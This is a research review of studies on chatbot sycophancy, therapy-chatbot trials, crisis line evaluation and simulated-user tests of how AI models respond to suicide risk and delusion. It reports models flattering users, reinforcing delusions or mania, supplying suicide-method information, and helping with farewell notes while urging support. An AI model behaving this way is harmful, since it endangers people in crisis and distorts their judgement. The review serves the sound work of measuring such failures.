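Experiments on sycophancy come closer to isolating the effect of a reply, because researchers randomly decide whether the chatbot approves of what the user did. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that approved or disapproved of the poster's behaviour. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

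Afterwards, participants used seven-point scales to rate how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, take steps to improve the situation, or change their own behaviour. The table shows the effect of approval compared with disapproval, in scale points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with tone also varied | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
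| Imagined dispute, with supposed source also varied | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

Neither a warm, human tone nor telling participants that a person had written the reply changed these two outcomes. The effects were much smaller for real conflicts, where people know far more about the situation than the chatbot does. In all three experiments, approval changed people's opinion of themselves more than their willingness to do something about the conflict.

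The closest measure of behaviour in these experiments was a message that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. After a disapproving reply from the chatbot, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an approving one. The difference is large, but writing an apology in a survey is much easier than giving one to an angry friend.

It isn't clear how much of the effect comes from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot by having a second model remove validating language from the replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other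 person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so both results can be right. But the disapproving replies may account for much of the effect they found. If so, a chatbot that disagrees can make people more willing to apologise, and flattery does little to change their willingness.

Whether the flattered participants were worse off is also debatable. In the imagined disputes, there was at least a consensus that the person had behaved badly. In the real ones, nobody had heard the other side. The researchers had also deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so some participants probably didn't owe anyone an apology.

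Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer, three-week experiment in which 1,364 US adults used a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about things they were considering or had already done. The researchers chose topics where uncritical approval could do some damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, which was more self-focused than the other chatbots' advice. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but reported spending just as much time with others.

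### Why people prefer the flattering reply

In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the approving chatbot's replies 0.46 points higher for quality (0.27 to 0.66) and their willingness to use it again 0.61 points higher (0.33 to 0.88). They also trusted it more.

Part of the explanation may be that people find it hard to recognise flattery directed at them. According to Stanford University (2026), where Cheng and colleagues work, participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as equally objective. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said users know that models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery is making them more self-centred and dogmatic.

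Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants try all three chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those participants were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity. Many users may therefore be choosing a chatbot for company rather than advice, which is reasonable if they came for company.

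The harm from a flattering reply is also harder to see than the benefits. The user feels understood at once, but the damage to a friendship comes later and partly hurts the friend, and nobody can observe what would have happened after an apology. The same applies, with far more at stake, when someone tells a chatbot that their family would be better off without them. If the chatbot agrees, the user might feel understood for the first time and rate the conversation highly.

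These preferences add to the worry about training chatbots on users' approval. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures, which show that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall but 25% of those about relationships. Flattery may also make advice more persuasive. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people followed advice more often when the model had flattered them more, but this result was exploratory, and sycophancy as a whole had no clear link to following advice.

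### From a reply to an act

Chatbots have changed real behaviour in other experiments, although the Reddit experiment might suggest that they change only what people say. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI models raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The petitions were on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI competed with professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm to persuade people to give to charity from a £1 bonus. The AI raised 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than the canvassers did (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1).

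The petition experiments also tested whether changes in attitude and behaviour go together. The researchers compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and then eight persuasion strategies. The versions that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that won the most signatures. People's attitudes changed more when they learned more from the conversation, but how much they learned had little to do with whether they signed. This complicates the lesson of the conspiracy experiments, where it was mainly facts that changed people's minds. The chatbot that is best at correcting a man's belief about his neighbour might not be the best at stopping him from harming that neighbour.

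After talking to a chatbot, people signed petitions and gave money, but Reddit users did not stop posting toxic comments. It is unclear why, because the experiments differed in many ways, including the models, the participants and whether the researchers paid them. The most obvious difference is in what people had to do. Signing a petition or giving away part of a bonus is a single small act, while the Reddit users had to restrain themselves for weeks, in arguments where they were angry and the chatbot was absent.

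If that explanation is right, a chatbot is more likely to get a suicidal user to message a friend before the conversation ends than to change how they handle the next crisis alone. It would also mean that a chatbot can influence someone who plans to act tonight more than the Reddit result suggests, whether by discouraging or encouraging them. But people have far stronger reasons not to kill themselves or attack someone than not to sign a petition, so an effect of 10 percentage points on signatures is very weak evidence of how many people a chatbot could push into violence or suicide.

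## Trials of mental health chatbots and research on crisis lines

Clinical trials of mental health chatbots are more relevant to people in danger than experiments on petitions or quarrels, because their participants have depression, anxiety or another mental health problem. But many of these trials exclude people at acute risk of suicide, and very few measure suicidal thoughts or attempts. Crisis line counselors, by contrast, have talked to suicidal people for decades. Researchers have often measured whether the calls help, but hardly ever with a control group.

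### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a therapy chatbot, by further training a language model on mental health dialogues. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot with 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted the Therabot group to chat every day, and for another four weeks they could keep using it without prompts. On average they sent 260 messages and spent about six hours in the app.

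The table gives the results as reported in the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. The first two rows show point changes on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale that runs from 0 to 27. The other two show how much more people's symptoms improved with Therabot than on the waiting list, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

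| Measure | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, Therabot group | −6.13 | −7.93 |
| Depression, waiting list | −2.63 | −4.22 |
| Anxiety, advantage of Therabot | 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Weight concerns, advantage of Therabot | 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

The average Therabot user's PHQ-9 score fell by more than 5 points, the threshold for a clinically meaningful improvement. But people on the waiting list improved too, so the difference between the groups was only 3.5 points after four weeks and 3.7 after eight. Even that difference may overstate the effect of the conversations, because people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, while Therabot users had daily prompts, a new app and the hope that it would work. Heinz and colleagues say future research needs an active control group, which would get some comparable attention.

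Trained staff checked Therabot's replies after they were sent and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including expressions of suicidal ideation, and 13 times to correct replies, for example when Therabot had given medical advice. Participants sent roughly 27,000 messages, so staff made about one correction for every 2,000 participant messages.

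That is a low rate, but these participants were not the people most likely to prompt a dangerous reply. According to the registry record in Veeva's *Chatbot for depression, anxiety and eating disorders*, the trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. The trial also tested Therabot with staff as backup, so nobody knows how the 15 conversations would have ended without them. The last question of the PHQ-9 asks about thoughts of death and self-harm, but a change in the total score doesn't show whether answers to that question changed.

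### Other trials of therapy chatbots

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with a stronger comparison. The researchers randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks of a conversational AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Anxiety, on a scale from 0 to 21, fell 2.17 points more with the chatbot than with group therapy (95% interval 1.67 to 2.67) and 2.15 points more than on the waiting list. Depression fell 1.99 points more than on the waiting list. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress didn't differ between the groups. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that most of the advantage remained three months after treatment ended.

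The two figures for anxiety are almost identical, so group therapy reduced anxiety no more than waiting did. This makes the chatbot's advantage over group therapy less impressive than if group therapy had worked. ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that the chatbot and group therapy had similar results for depression.

The students had mild to moderate distress, and the outcomes that ReachMD lists don't include suicidal thoughts. As in the Therabot trial, the chatbot had human backup. According to a university press release on EurekAlert!, a support team is available around the clock and gets an alert when the system detects acute distress. Four of the 336 chatbot users and five of the 331 people in group therapy had a brief rise in distress, and nobody had a serious adverse event. But even if the true rate of serious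 adverse events were almost 1%, a group of 336 people could easily have none.

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025) shows how a trial can avoid testing what a chatbot says to suicidal users. Campellone, Flom and colleagues gave 81 adults a generative version of Woebot, an older therapy chatbot that follows fixed rules, and gave 79 the rules-based version, for two weeks. They excluded people who had suicidal ideation with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year. Even so, a program that looked for clear intent to harm oneself or others flagged at least one message from 25% of the generative group and 17% of the rules-based group, though some of these were probably false alarms.

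When the filter flagged a message, the app offered the user a list of helplines instead of passing the message to the language model. After the trial, the researchers read all 2,207 generated replies and found that none had broken their rules against things like medical advice and diagnosis. One odd reply told someone with a hangover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". But the model only answered messages that the filter had classed as safe, so the result doesn't show how it would have responded to flagged messages. The company that makes Woebot paid for the trial and employed everyone who wrote it up.

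Most people who tell a chatbot about a crisis use a general assistant rather than a therapy app. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or a group that only answered questionnaires. This trial, too, was about depression, anxiety and well-being.

### Studies that enrolled or screened for people at risk

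Jaroszewski, Bailen and colleagues at Harvard Medical School note that trials of digital treatments often exclude people who have had suicidal thoughts in the past. There are good reasons to keep suicidal people out of an untested treatment, but these exclusions are broader than they need to be. The researchers describe a randomised trial of an app for body dysmorphic disorder that excluded only people with active suicidal ideation in the last month.

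Bryan, Hay and colleagues (2026), in *OTX-202 Smartphone App to Reduce Suicidal Ideation Among High-Risk Transition-Age Youth*, went further and recruited 59 people aged 18 to 25 because they had recently considered or attempted suicide. Participants used an app that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy for suicidal people, alongside their usual outpatient care, and completed weekly assessments for 12 weeks. The app isn't a chatbot and the study had no control group, but the study shows that researchers can enrol people at high risk, at least when those people are already receiving care.

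*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) did measure suicidal thoughts, in two groups of US adults recruited online to use a generative wellness chatbot called Sona. Everyone answered the PHQ-9, and a clinician called anyone who reported thoughts in the past two weeks of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. In the first group, 81 of 624 people (13%) reported such thoughts. In the second, which included only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, 133 of 650 (20.5%) did.

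Thirty days later, about half of those who answered a second questionnaire no longer reported suicidal thoughts (22 of 47 in the first group and 45 of 83 in the second). These figures don't show that Sona helped, because there was no control group, about 40% of those who had reported suicidal thoughts didn't answer the second questionnaire, and people who report such thoughts one day often don't report them a month later anyway.

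The first questionnaire is also a poor measure of how many people were in danger. Twenty-two people from the first group completed a fuller assessment with a clinician. Fifteen answered no to every question about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts, and none of the other seven was thinking of suicide at that moment. Participants may have been less candid with a stranger on the phone than on a form, or the form may have recorded a passing mood. Either way, a chatbot study that relies on that one question will count many people who have no harmful plan.

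Randomised trials that measure such outcomes are even rarer. *Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention* (2025) screened 1,101 records up to May 2025 for randomised trials of AI that had a suicide-related outcome. It found six and reports a total of 793 participants. The Therabot trial is not one of the six.

Three of the six used machine learning to predict how patients in other treatments would fare. One counted suicide attempts among 152 soldiers over two years, one followed suicidal ideation in 249 older adults, and one looked at whether 62 adolescents stopped injuring themselves. A fourth trial, with veterans at high risk, tested whether an algorithm could predict which treatment would help which patients, and counted suicidal events over 12 months. The fifth tested suggested replies for helpline counsellors, and the sixth tested encouraging users of an app to contact a crisis service.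 AI wasn't the treatment in the trials that measured attempts or ideation, and none of the six tested whether talking with a chatbot makes people less suicidal.

### How crisis lines measure their calls

Crisis line workers have long had to show that they talk callers down. The simplest way to check is to rate the caller's distress and wish to die at the start and end of the call. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2025) summarises an early American study of this kind. Callers' intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain all fell during the call. Over the next few weeks, hopelessness and pain kept falling but intent to die did not, and 43% of the callers had suicidal thoughts again.

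Text-based crisis services are the closest human equivalent of a chatbot, and their results are less impressive than those for phone calls. Nearly half of the suicidal people who used the Lifeline's chat service reported being less suicidal by the end, and about the same share did at Crisis Text Line, a US text-message service.

*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (2026), a review of services that people can use without an appointment, covers nine studies of phone lines, all of which report a fall in suicidal distress. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people call when they feel at their worst, and many would feel somewhat better half an hour later even if nobody answered. Measuring that improvement would require a control group, but a crisis line could not ethically leave a random half of its calls unanswered.

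Callers may also answer too favourably when the person asking has just helped them. To avoid this, some researchers listen silently to calls or rate recordings. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviews several such studies. In one study, two raters analysed 100 taped calls to an Australian helpline for young people. Suicidal ideation fell significantly during the calls, but 14% of callers were still suicidal at the end.

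Another team listened in on 1,431 calls to an American network in 2003 and 2004. In half of the calls, helpers didn't ask about suicidal thoughts, and in 15.6% they fell below minimum standards. In four calls, the helper told the caller to go ahead and kill himself. In two others, the caller was in immediate danger and the researchers had to start a rescue because the helper hadn't.

These calls are more than 20 years old, and practice has probably improved. In a study of Californian hotlines in 2014, counsellors at centres in the national network asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centres. Still, the older figures show that the human counsellors with whom chatbots are compared make mistakes. Outright encouragement occurred in four of 1,431 calls, or about 0.3%, and a chatbot with the same rate would produce many such replies every week.

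Hoffberg and colleagues found 33 studies of crisis lines. Only two were randomised, and the team judged 80% of the 33 to have a high risk of bias. Like the chatbot trials, many of these studies excluded the people at highest risk.

The better of the two randomised studies randomised the counsellors' training instead of the callers, so it had a control group without turning anyone away. Crisis centres in the US network took turns to receive a suicide intervention course called ASIST, and researchers monitored 1,507 calls in 2008 and 2009. Callers who reached a counsellor with the training had 1.74 times the odds of becoming less suicidal during the call (95% interval 1.39 to 2.18). They were also more likely to become less depressed, less overwhelmed and more hopeful. The study shows that what the counsellor says affects how suicidal the caller seems at the end, which nobody has yet shown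 for chatbots. It doesn't show how much better a call is than no call.

### Following callers after they hang up

Gould and colleagues interviewed 437 suicidal adults who had called the Lifeline in 2020 or 2021, on average 13 days after the call. Almost 98% said the call had helped them, and 88% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. Two-thirds had worked out a plan with the counsellor for coping with future suicidal thoughts, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities for Improvement* (2026).

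The 88% comes from interviews with a little over a third of the 1,169 callers whom counsellors asked for permission to pass on their details. Counsellors didn't approach anyone who needed emergency services, and anyone who had died couldn't take part. Interviewers asked to what extent the call had stopped people from killing themselves, and counted both "a lot" and "a little" as yes. But the Maryland Foundation for Psychiatry's *Most Callers Say 988 Suicide And Crisis Lifeline Saved Their Lives* reports that only a little over half of callers had been even somewhat likely to act on their suicidal thoughts. Unless the 88% leaves out people who said they hadn't been at risk of acting, many callers credited the Lifeline with preventing a suicide attempt they probably wouldn't have made.

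Other researchers have studied what callers do after they call. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* describes 2,000 young callers whom staff at a Chinese hotline assessed as being at high risk. The researchers followed up 1,656 of them during the next year and found that 278 (16.8%) had carried out a suicidal act. The true percentage may be higher, because the callers they lost track of had more often reported a high intent to die. The study had no comparison group of similar people who never called, so it can't show whether the hotline lowered that percentage. It does show that a service can keep track of most of its callers for a year and record what they do.

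### Suicide deaths after the launch of 988

In July 2022 the Lifeline's ten-digit number became 988, and the US government put more than $1.5 billion into the service. In an April 2026 research letter in JAMA, Patel, Liu and Jena looked for an effect of this change on suicide deaths. They used earlier trends to forecast 39,901 suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 between July 2022 and December 2024. The actual number was 35,529. The table compares deaths with the forecast for several groups, using figures from AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026).

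| Group | Suicide deaths compared with forecast (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Ages 15 to 34, whole country | −11.0% (−13.1 to −8.7) |
| Ages 15 to 34, ten states where calls grew most (by 146%) | −18.2% (−21.1 to −15.2) |
| Ages 15 to 34, ten states where calls grew least (by 24%) | −10.6% (−13.2 to −7.9) |
| Ages 65 and over | −4.5% (−7.1 to −1.8) |

Several checks support the idea that 988 helped. Young people use the line more than older people, and their suicides fell further below the forecast. Cancer deaths, which a crisis line can't affect, didn't change significantly. In England, which had no comparable change to its crisis lines, suicide among young people didn't fall in the same way.

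However, the comparison between states suggests that something other than extra calls to 988 accounts for a large part of the drop in deaths, or that the forecast was too high. In the group of states where calls grew by only 24%, deaths were still 10.6% below the forecast. A straight line through the two groups of states implies that deaths would be about 9% below the forecast even if calls hadn't grown at all. This estimate is crude and ignores texts and chats.

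The remaining difference between the states may not be due to 988 either. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher at Syracuse University, says in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* that states with more calls may also be investing more in suicide prevention generally. A chatbot study of the same design would also have to separate the effect of chatbots from that of 988, because ChatGPT came out only four months after 988 did.

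### AI inside crisis services

Crisis services have started to use AI to support their staff, which is safer and easier to test than letting it answer people on its own. *Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention* reports a trial of suggested replies at 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. For each incoming message, a language model offered the counsellor five replies from successful past chats, and the counsellor then wrote their own. Counsellors found the suggestions helpful 83% of the time and answered faster, but they didn't become more confident in their own abilities. Nobody has yet shown that the tool makes the people who contact the helpline less suicidal.

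AI can also be used in training. *Use of a Conversational Agent for Training Mental Health Professionals* (Nobile, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which professionals practised safety planning with a conversational agent. A safety plan sets out what a suicidal person will do, and whom they will contact, in the next crisis. The pilot examined whether the training was feasible and acceptable to professionals. The ASIST trial offers a more demanding test, which is whether people who later talk to the trained counsellors end up less suicidal.

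A third use is triage, in which software picks out the people a human should contact first. In the second stage of the Sona study, a language model read every finished conversation and alerted clinicians if it found signs of suicidal ideation, self-harm or an imminent threat to others. On a separate set of dialogues labelled by clinical experts, it detected all 58 cases of ongoing suicidal ideation and raised a false alarm in 2 of 309 dialogues without warning signs. The test left out ambiguous dialogues, which are probably the hardest to classify.

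Reaching people was harder than detection. Clinicians started trying to contact people about 11 minutes after an alert, on average, but reached only 31% of them in the first group and 42% in the second. Text messages accounted for 28 of the 98 successful contacts in the second group. Of the 56 people in the first group who didn't answer the phone and were emailed instead, only two replied.

The only person whom clinicians found to be in acute danger triggered an alert at the start of the study but didn't answer calls, emails or texts. After another alert a month later, the person replied by text and disclosed current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. They declined to make a safety plan, so the clinician asked the county crisis service to check on them. When the police arrived, the person denied any intent to die. Researchers who recorded only that last answer would have counted the person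 as safe.

Many of the people whom clinicians couldn't reach kept talking to Sona, including 48 of the 56 in the first group, who had 444 more conversations between them. Glasner and colleagues warn that continued use doesn't mean a person is safe. But the chatbot was the only part of the service still in contact with these people, so the quality of its replies mattered more than the quality of its alerts.

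### Whether people contact a helpline after a referral

Most chatbots can't have a clinician phone the user, so they give the number of a crisis line and leave the user to call. Most people don't call a crisis line that a search engine shows them, and there is very little evidence that a chatbot's referral does better, although companies and researchers commonly treat it as the safe reply. In *Chatbot Safety*, Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, writes that he knows of only one study of whether users follow such referrals. About a third of users in that study said they would, but nobody checked how many did, and Insel thinks the real figure is probably far lower.

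The study took place on Koko, a peer support app, where a classifier flagged posts that suggested acute distress. The researchers randomly assigned the people who wrote them to receive either the usual referral or a short automated exchange about what was stopping them from contacting a crisis service. Within hours, use of crisis services was 23% higher among those who got the extra messages, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention*. If that is a relative increase, and about a third would have followed the referral anyway, that is seven or eight more people per hundred. The reviewers rated the evidence as weak because the participants had chosen to use the platform, the follow-up lasted only a few hours, and the assessment wasn't blinded. Insel's point about unverified calls also applies.

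Even so, the result suggests that a chatbot could do more than give someone a crisis line's number. It can ask about and address their fears of calling, for example that the line might send the police or have them hospitalised against their will. Ueda-Ballmer told Scientific American that many people in a recent survey worried about forced hospitalisation, although a 2024 white paper found that involuntary rescues are rare. Insel argues for going further with "warm handoffs", where the system connects the person to a crisis service or has someone book an appointment for them.

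Another option is to give some of the help immediately. Ajmani and colleagues describe an experiment on the social media site Tumblr that offered a single short online session to people who had searched for terms related to self-harm or suicide. The session reduced self-hatred, but that doesn't show that it reduced self-harm.

Low uptake of crisis lines also affects what chatbots should be compared with. In Ueda-Ballmer's survey of adults under 50, far more people said they might turn to generative AI for support than to 988. Many of them wouldn't have called a crisis line anyway, so a conversation with a chatbot wouldn't replace a call.

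### Measures that chatbot studies could borrow

Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, find that research on chatbots and young people's suicide risk relies almost entirely on single prompts written by researchers, and that chatbots' real effect on that risk is unknown. All four work at Crisis Text Line. They call for studies that follow young users over time, which could use existing measures.

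Asking people at the beginning and end of a conversation how much they want to die may be the most useful measure, as well as the simplest. In the early study that Gould and colleagues summarise, callers' intent to die at the end of the call was the best independent predictor of whether they had suicidal thoughts, made plans or attempted suicide in the following weeks. This finding gives some support for using stated intent as a surrogate outcome, and scores for chatbots' replies mostly lack such support. It doesn't prove that lowering stated intent lowers the risk, and people who leave mid-conversation won't answer the second question.

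The scales used to monitor crisis calls avoid some of these problems because they don't require the person seeking help to answer extra questions. Monitors score the caller as well as the counsellor, noting whether the caller becomes less overwhelmed or more hopeful during the call, whereas most tests of chatbots score only the chatbot's replies. An LLM judge could rate users' messages in real transcripts the same way, if researchers first checked its ratings against those of trained human monitors. Rating chatbots and crisis counsellors on the same scale would also let researchers compare them directly, including how often each does something inexcusable.

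Follow-up interviews would be harder for a chatbot company to arrange than for a crisis line, but the company could reuse existing questions. Gould and colleagues asked callers whether they had had thoughts of suicide since the call, and let them answer that the call had made things worse. A chatbot study needs that option even more than a crisis line study does. It would also need to interview people who stopped using the chatbot, since they are the most likely to say it made things worse.

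Researchers would do well to agree on their measures early. Vibrant Emotional Health (2024), which administers the 988 crisis line, acknowledges that crisis centres record contacts with people at imminent risk in different ways, and that this makes it hard to judge accurately how well the service works. A few companies run most of the world's chatbot conversations, so they could avoid this inconsistency more easily than a network of over 200 centres.

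These measures were designed for suicide and would need more work before they could apply to other harmful plans. Callers in despair can say how much they want to die, and often want to be asked. But a man who believes his neighbour is poisoning him may not admit what he is planning, and may avoid a follow-up call two weeks later if he has carried out his plan.

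## Tests with simulated users in suicidal crisis or delusion

Researchers can test chatbots with simulated users, since it would be unethical to have a suicidal person talk to a chatbot to find out whether it makes things worse. They can also have dozens of chatbots talk to the same simulated user. In this section, "dissuasion" and "encouragement" refer only to what a chatbot writes.

### The steps of a test

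VERA-MH, short for Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health, is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Its developers compared its scores with clinicians' ratings and published the results, including the unflattering ones, as Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. All ten authors work for Spring Health, the mental health company that built the test. The test has these steps:

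1. Clinicians write a persona with an age, a background, symptoms and one of four levels of suicide risk, from none to immediate. They also decide how openly the persona discloses suicidal thoughts.
2. A language model plays the persona in a conversation with the chatbot, for up to 20 turns or 4,000 words.
3. An LLM judge reads the conversation and fills in a form based on a clinical rubric.
4. The answers produce a rating on each of five dimensions: best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant. The worst thing the chatbot did on a dimension decides the rating.

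In the validation study, three language models each played ten personas with three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), for a total of 90 conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had taken part. The table shows how often the clinicians chose the worst rating.

| Dimension | Example of a harmful failure | Ratings of high potential for harm |
|---|---|---|
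| Detecting risk | Ignores a sign of suicidal thoughts | 1.5% |
| Confirming risk | Never asks clearly about suicidal thoughts or safety | 53.7% |
| Guiding to human care | Names no crisis service that is open day and night | 49.6% |
| Supportive conversation | Blames the user or validates too much | 0.7% |
| Keeping to an AI's limits | Diagnoses the user or gives information about suicide methods | 13.7% |

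The chatbots nearly always noticed the risk, and clinicians mostly marked them down for what they left out. Clinicians faulted a chatbot for excessive validation in only one of the 270 ratings of supportiveness. In ten ratings, they marked a chatbot down for giving information about suicide methods. This is a small share, but giving such information is a much worse failure than leaving out a phone number.

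Bentley and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Pairs of clinicians gave different ratings in 17% of comparisons. If they had assigned the same mix of ratings at random, they would have differed about 72% of the time. Alpha is one minus the ratio of those two numbers, or 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82).

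The LLM judge's alpha with the clinicians' majority rating was 0.81. This doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than a clinician, because a majority rating is steadier than any one person's and so easier to agree with. When Bentley and colleagues counted the judge as one more rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76.

Agreement was weaker on the cases where it matters most, those that a majority of clinicians considered potentially harmful. The judge caught between 77% and 85% of them, depending on which of four models was used. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". This is partly because the worst item decides the rating, so two people who read one sentence differently can end up at opposite ends of the scale.

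### Open encouragement has become rare

The largest of these tests comes from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models released since May 2024 and 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. LLM judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Clinicians understand fairly well how seven of the behaviours affect people in crisis, while the other seven are more exploratory.

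Transluce found almost no cases of the newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide, and these models connected users to human support much more often than older models did. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. According to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*, Chinese models did worse overall because they reinforced delusional thinking more often and directed users to real people less often.

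A quirk of the judges would not easily explain such a large fall across several companies. But Transluce could test the older models only through the interface for software developers, because companies had already removed them from their consumer apps. The apps may have had extra safeguards, and GPT-4o may have behaved differently for the people who used it in 2024 and 2025.

The percentages also don't show how often real users get such replies. Transluce made many of its simulated users deliberately difficult, which is sensible for finding weaknesses, but difficult users would be far less common in ordinary conversations.

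### Help with tasks, and replies that do two things at once

Many of the remaining problems arise when users ask the chatbot to do something for them. Transluce found that recent models still write fiction about suicide when the details suggest the story is about the user. They also occasionally help users make practical preparations for death, for example by writing farewell notes to loved ones. ChatGPT did the same for Sophie Rottenberg on her third request.

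A request like this makes the plan less visible, because the user asks for help with writing, such as a better ending to a letter, and doesn't say they want to die. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, said in Axios' *Study* (2026) that models aren't good at detecting distress in such requests and "they'll still help with the task". Some of these requests are hard even for a person to judge. Many people write about suicide without being suicidal, and writing may help some of those who are, so a chatbot that refused every such story would fail them.

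Axios reports that chatbots increasingly combine helpful and harmful behaviour in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and then supply a suicide-related story, help with practical preparations or a narrative that feeds a delusion. Older models more often supplied such material without expressing concern, so this is an improvement, though perhaps a small one for a user who ignores the advice and uses the material.

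Mixed replies are also hard to score. If a test adds up points, a reply can earn most of them for warmth and a helpline number and lose only a few for the harmful part. VERA-MH avoids this by basing the score on the worst item, but this causes the abrupt swings described above. Transluce scores each behaviour separately, which keeps both halves of the reply visible but provides no overall judgement of whether the reply was acceptable.

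### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

If harmful content is now uncommon, it may be more useful to measure how much help a reply contains. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. They also wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation, starting from a model's draft. A model's score is the weighted share of these criteria that its final reply meets.

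The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. Replies prepared by the clinicians scored 98.7%, but a high score was expected because the same clinicians had finalised the criteria. The median model did well on restraint and poorly on action, as the table shows.

| Dimension | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoids harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
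| Shows compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Identifies the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Offers resources the user can act on | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalates | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| States the limits of an AI | 8.3% | 84.6% |

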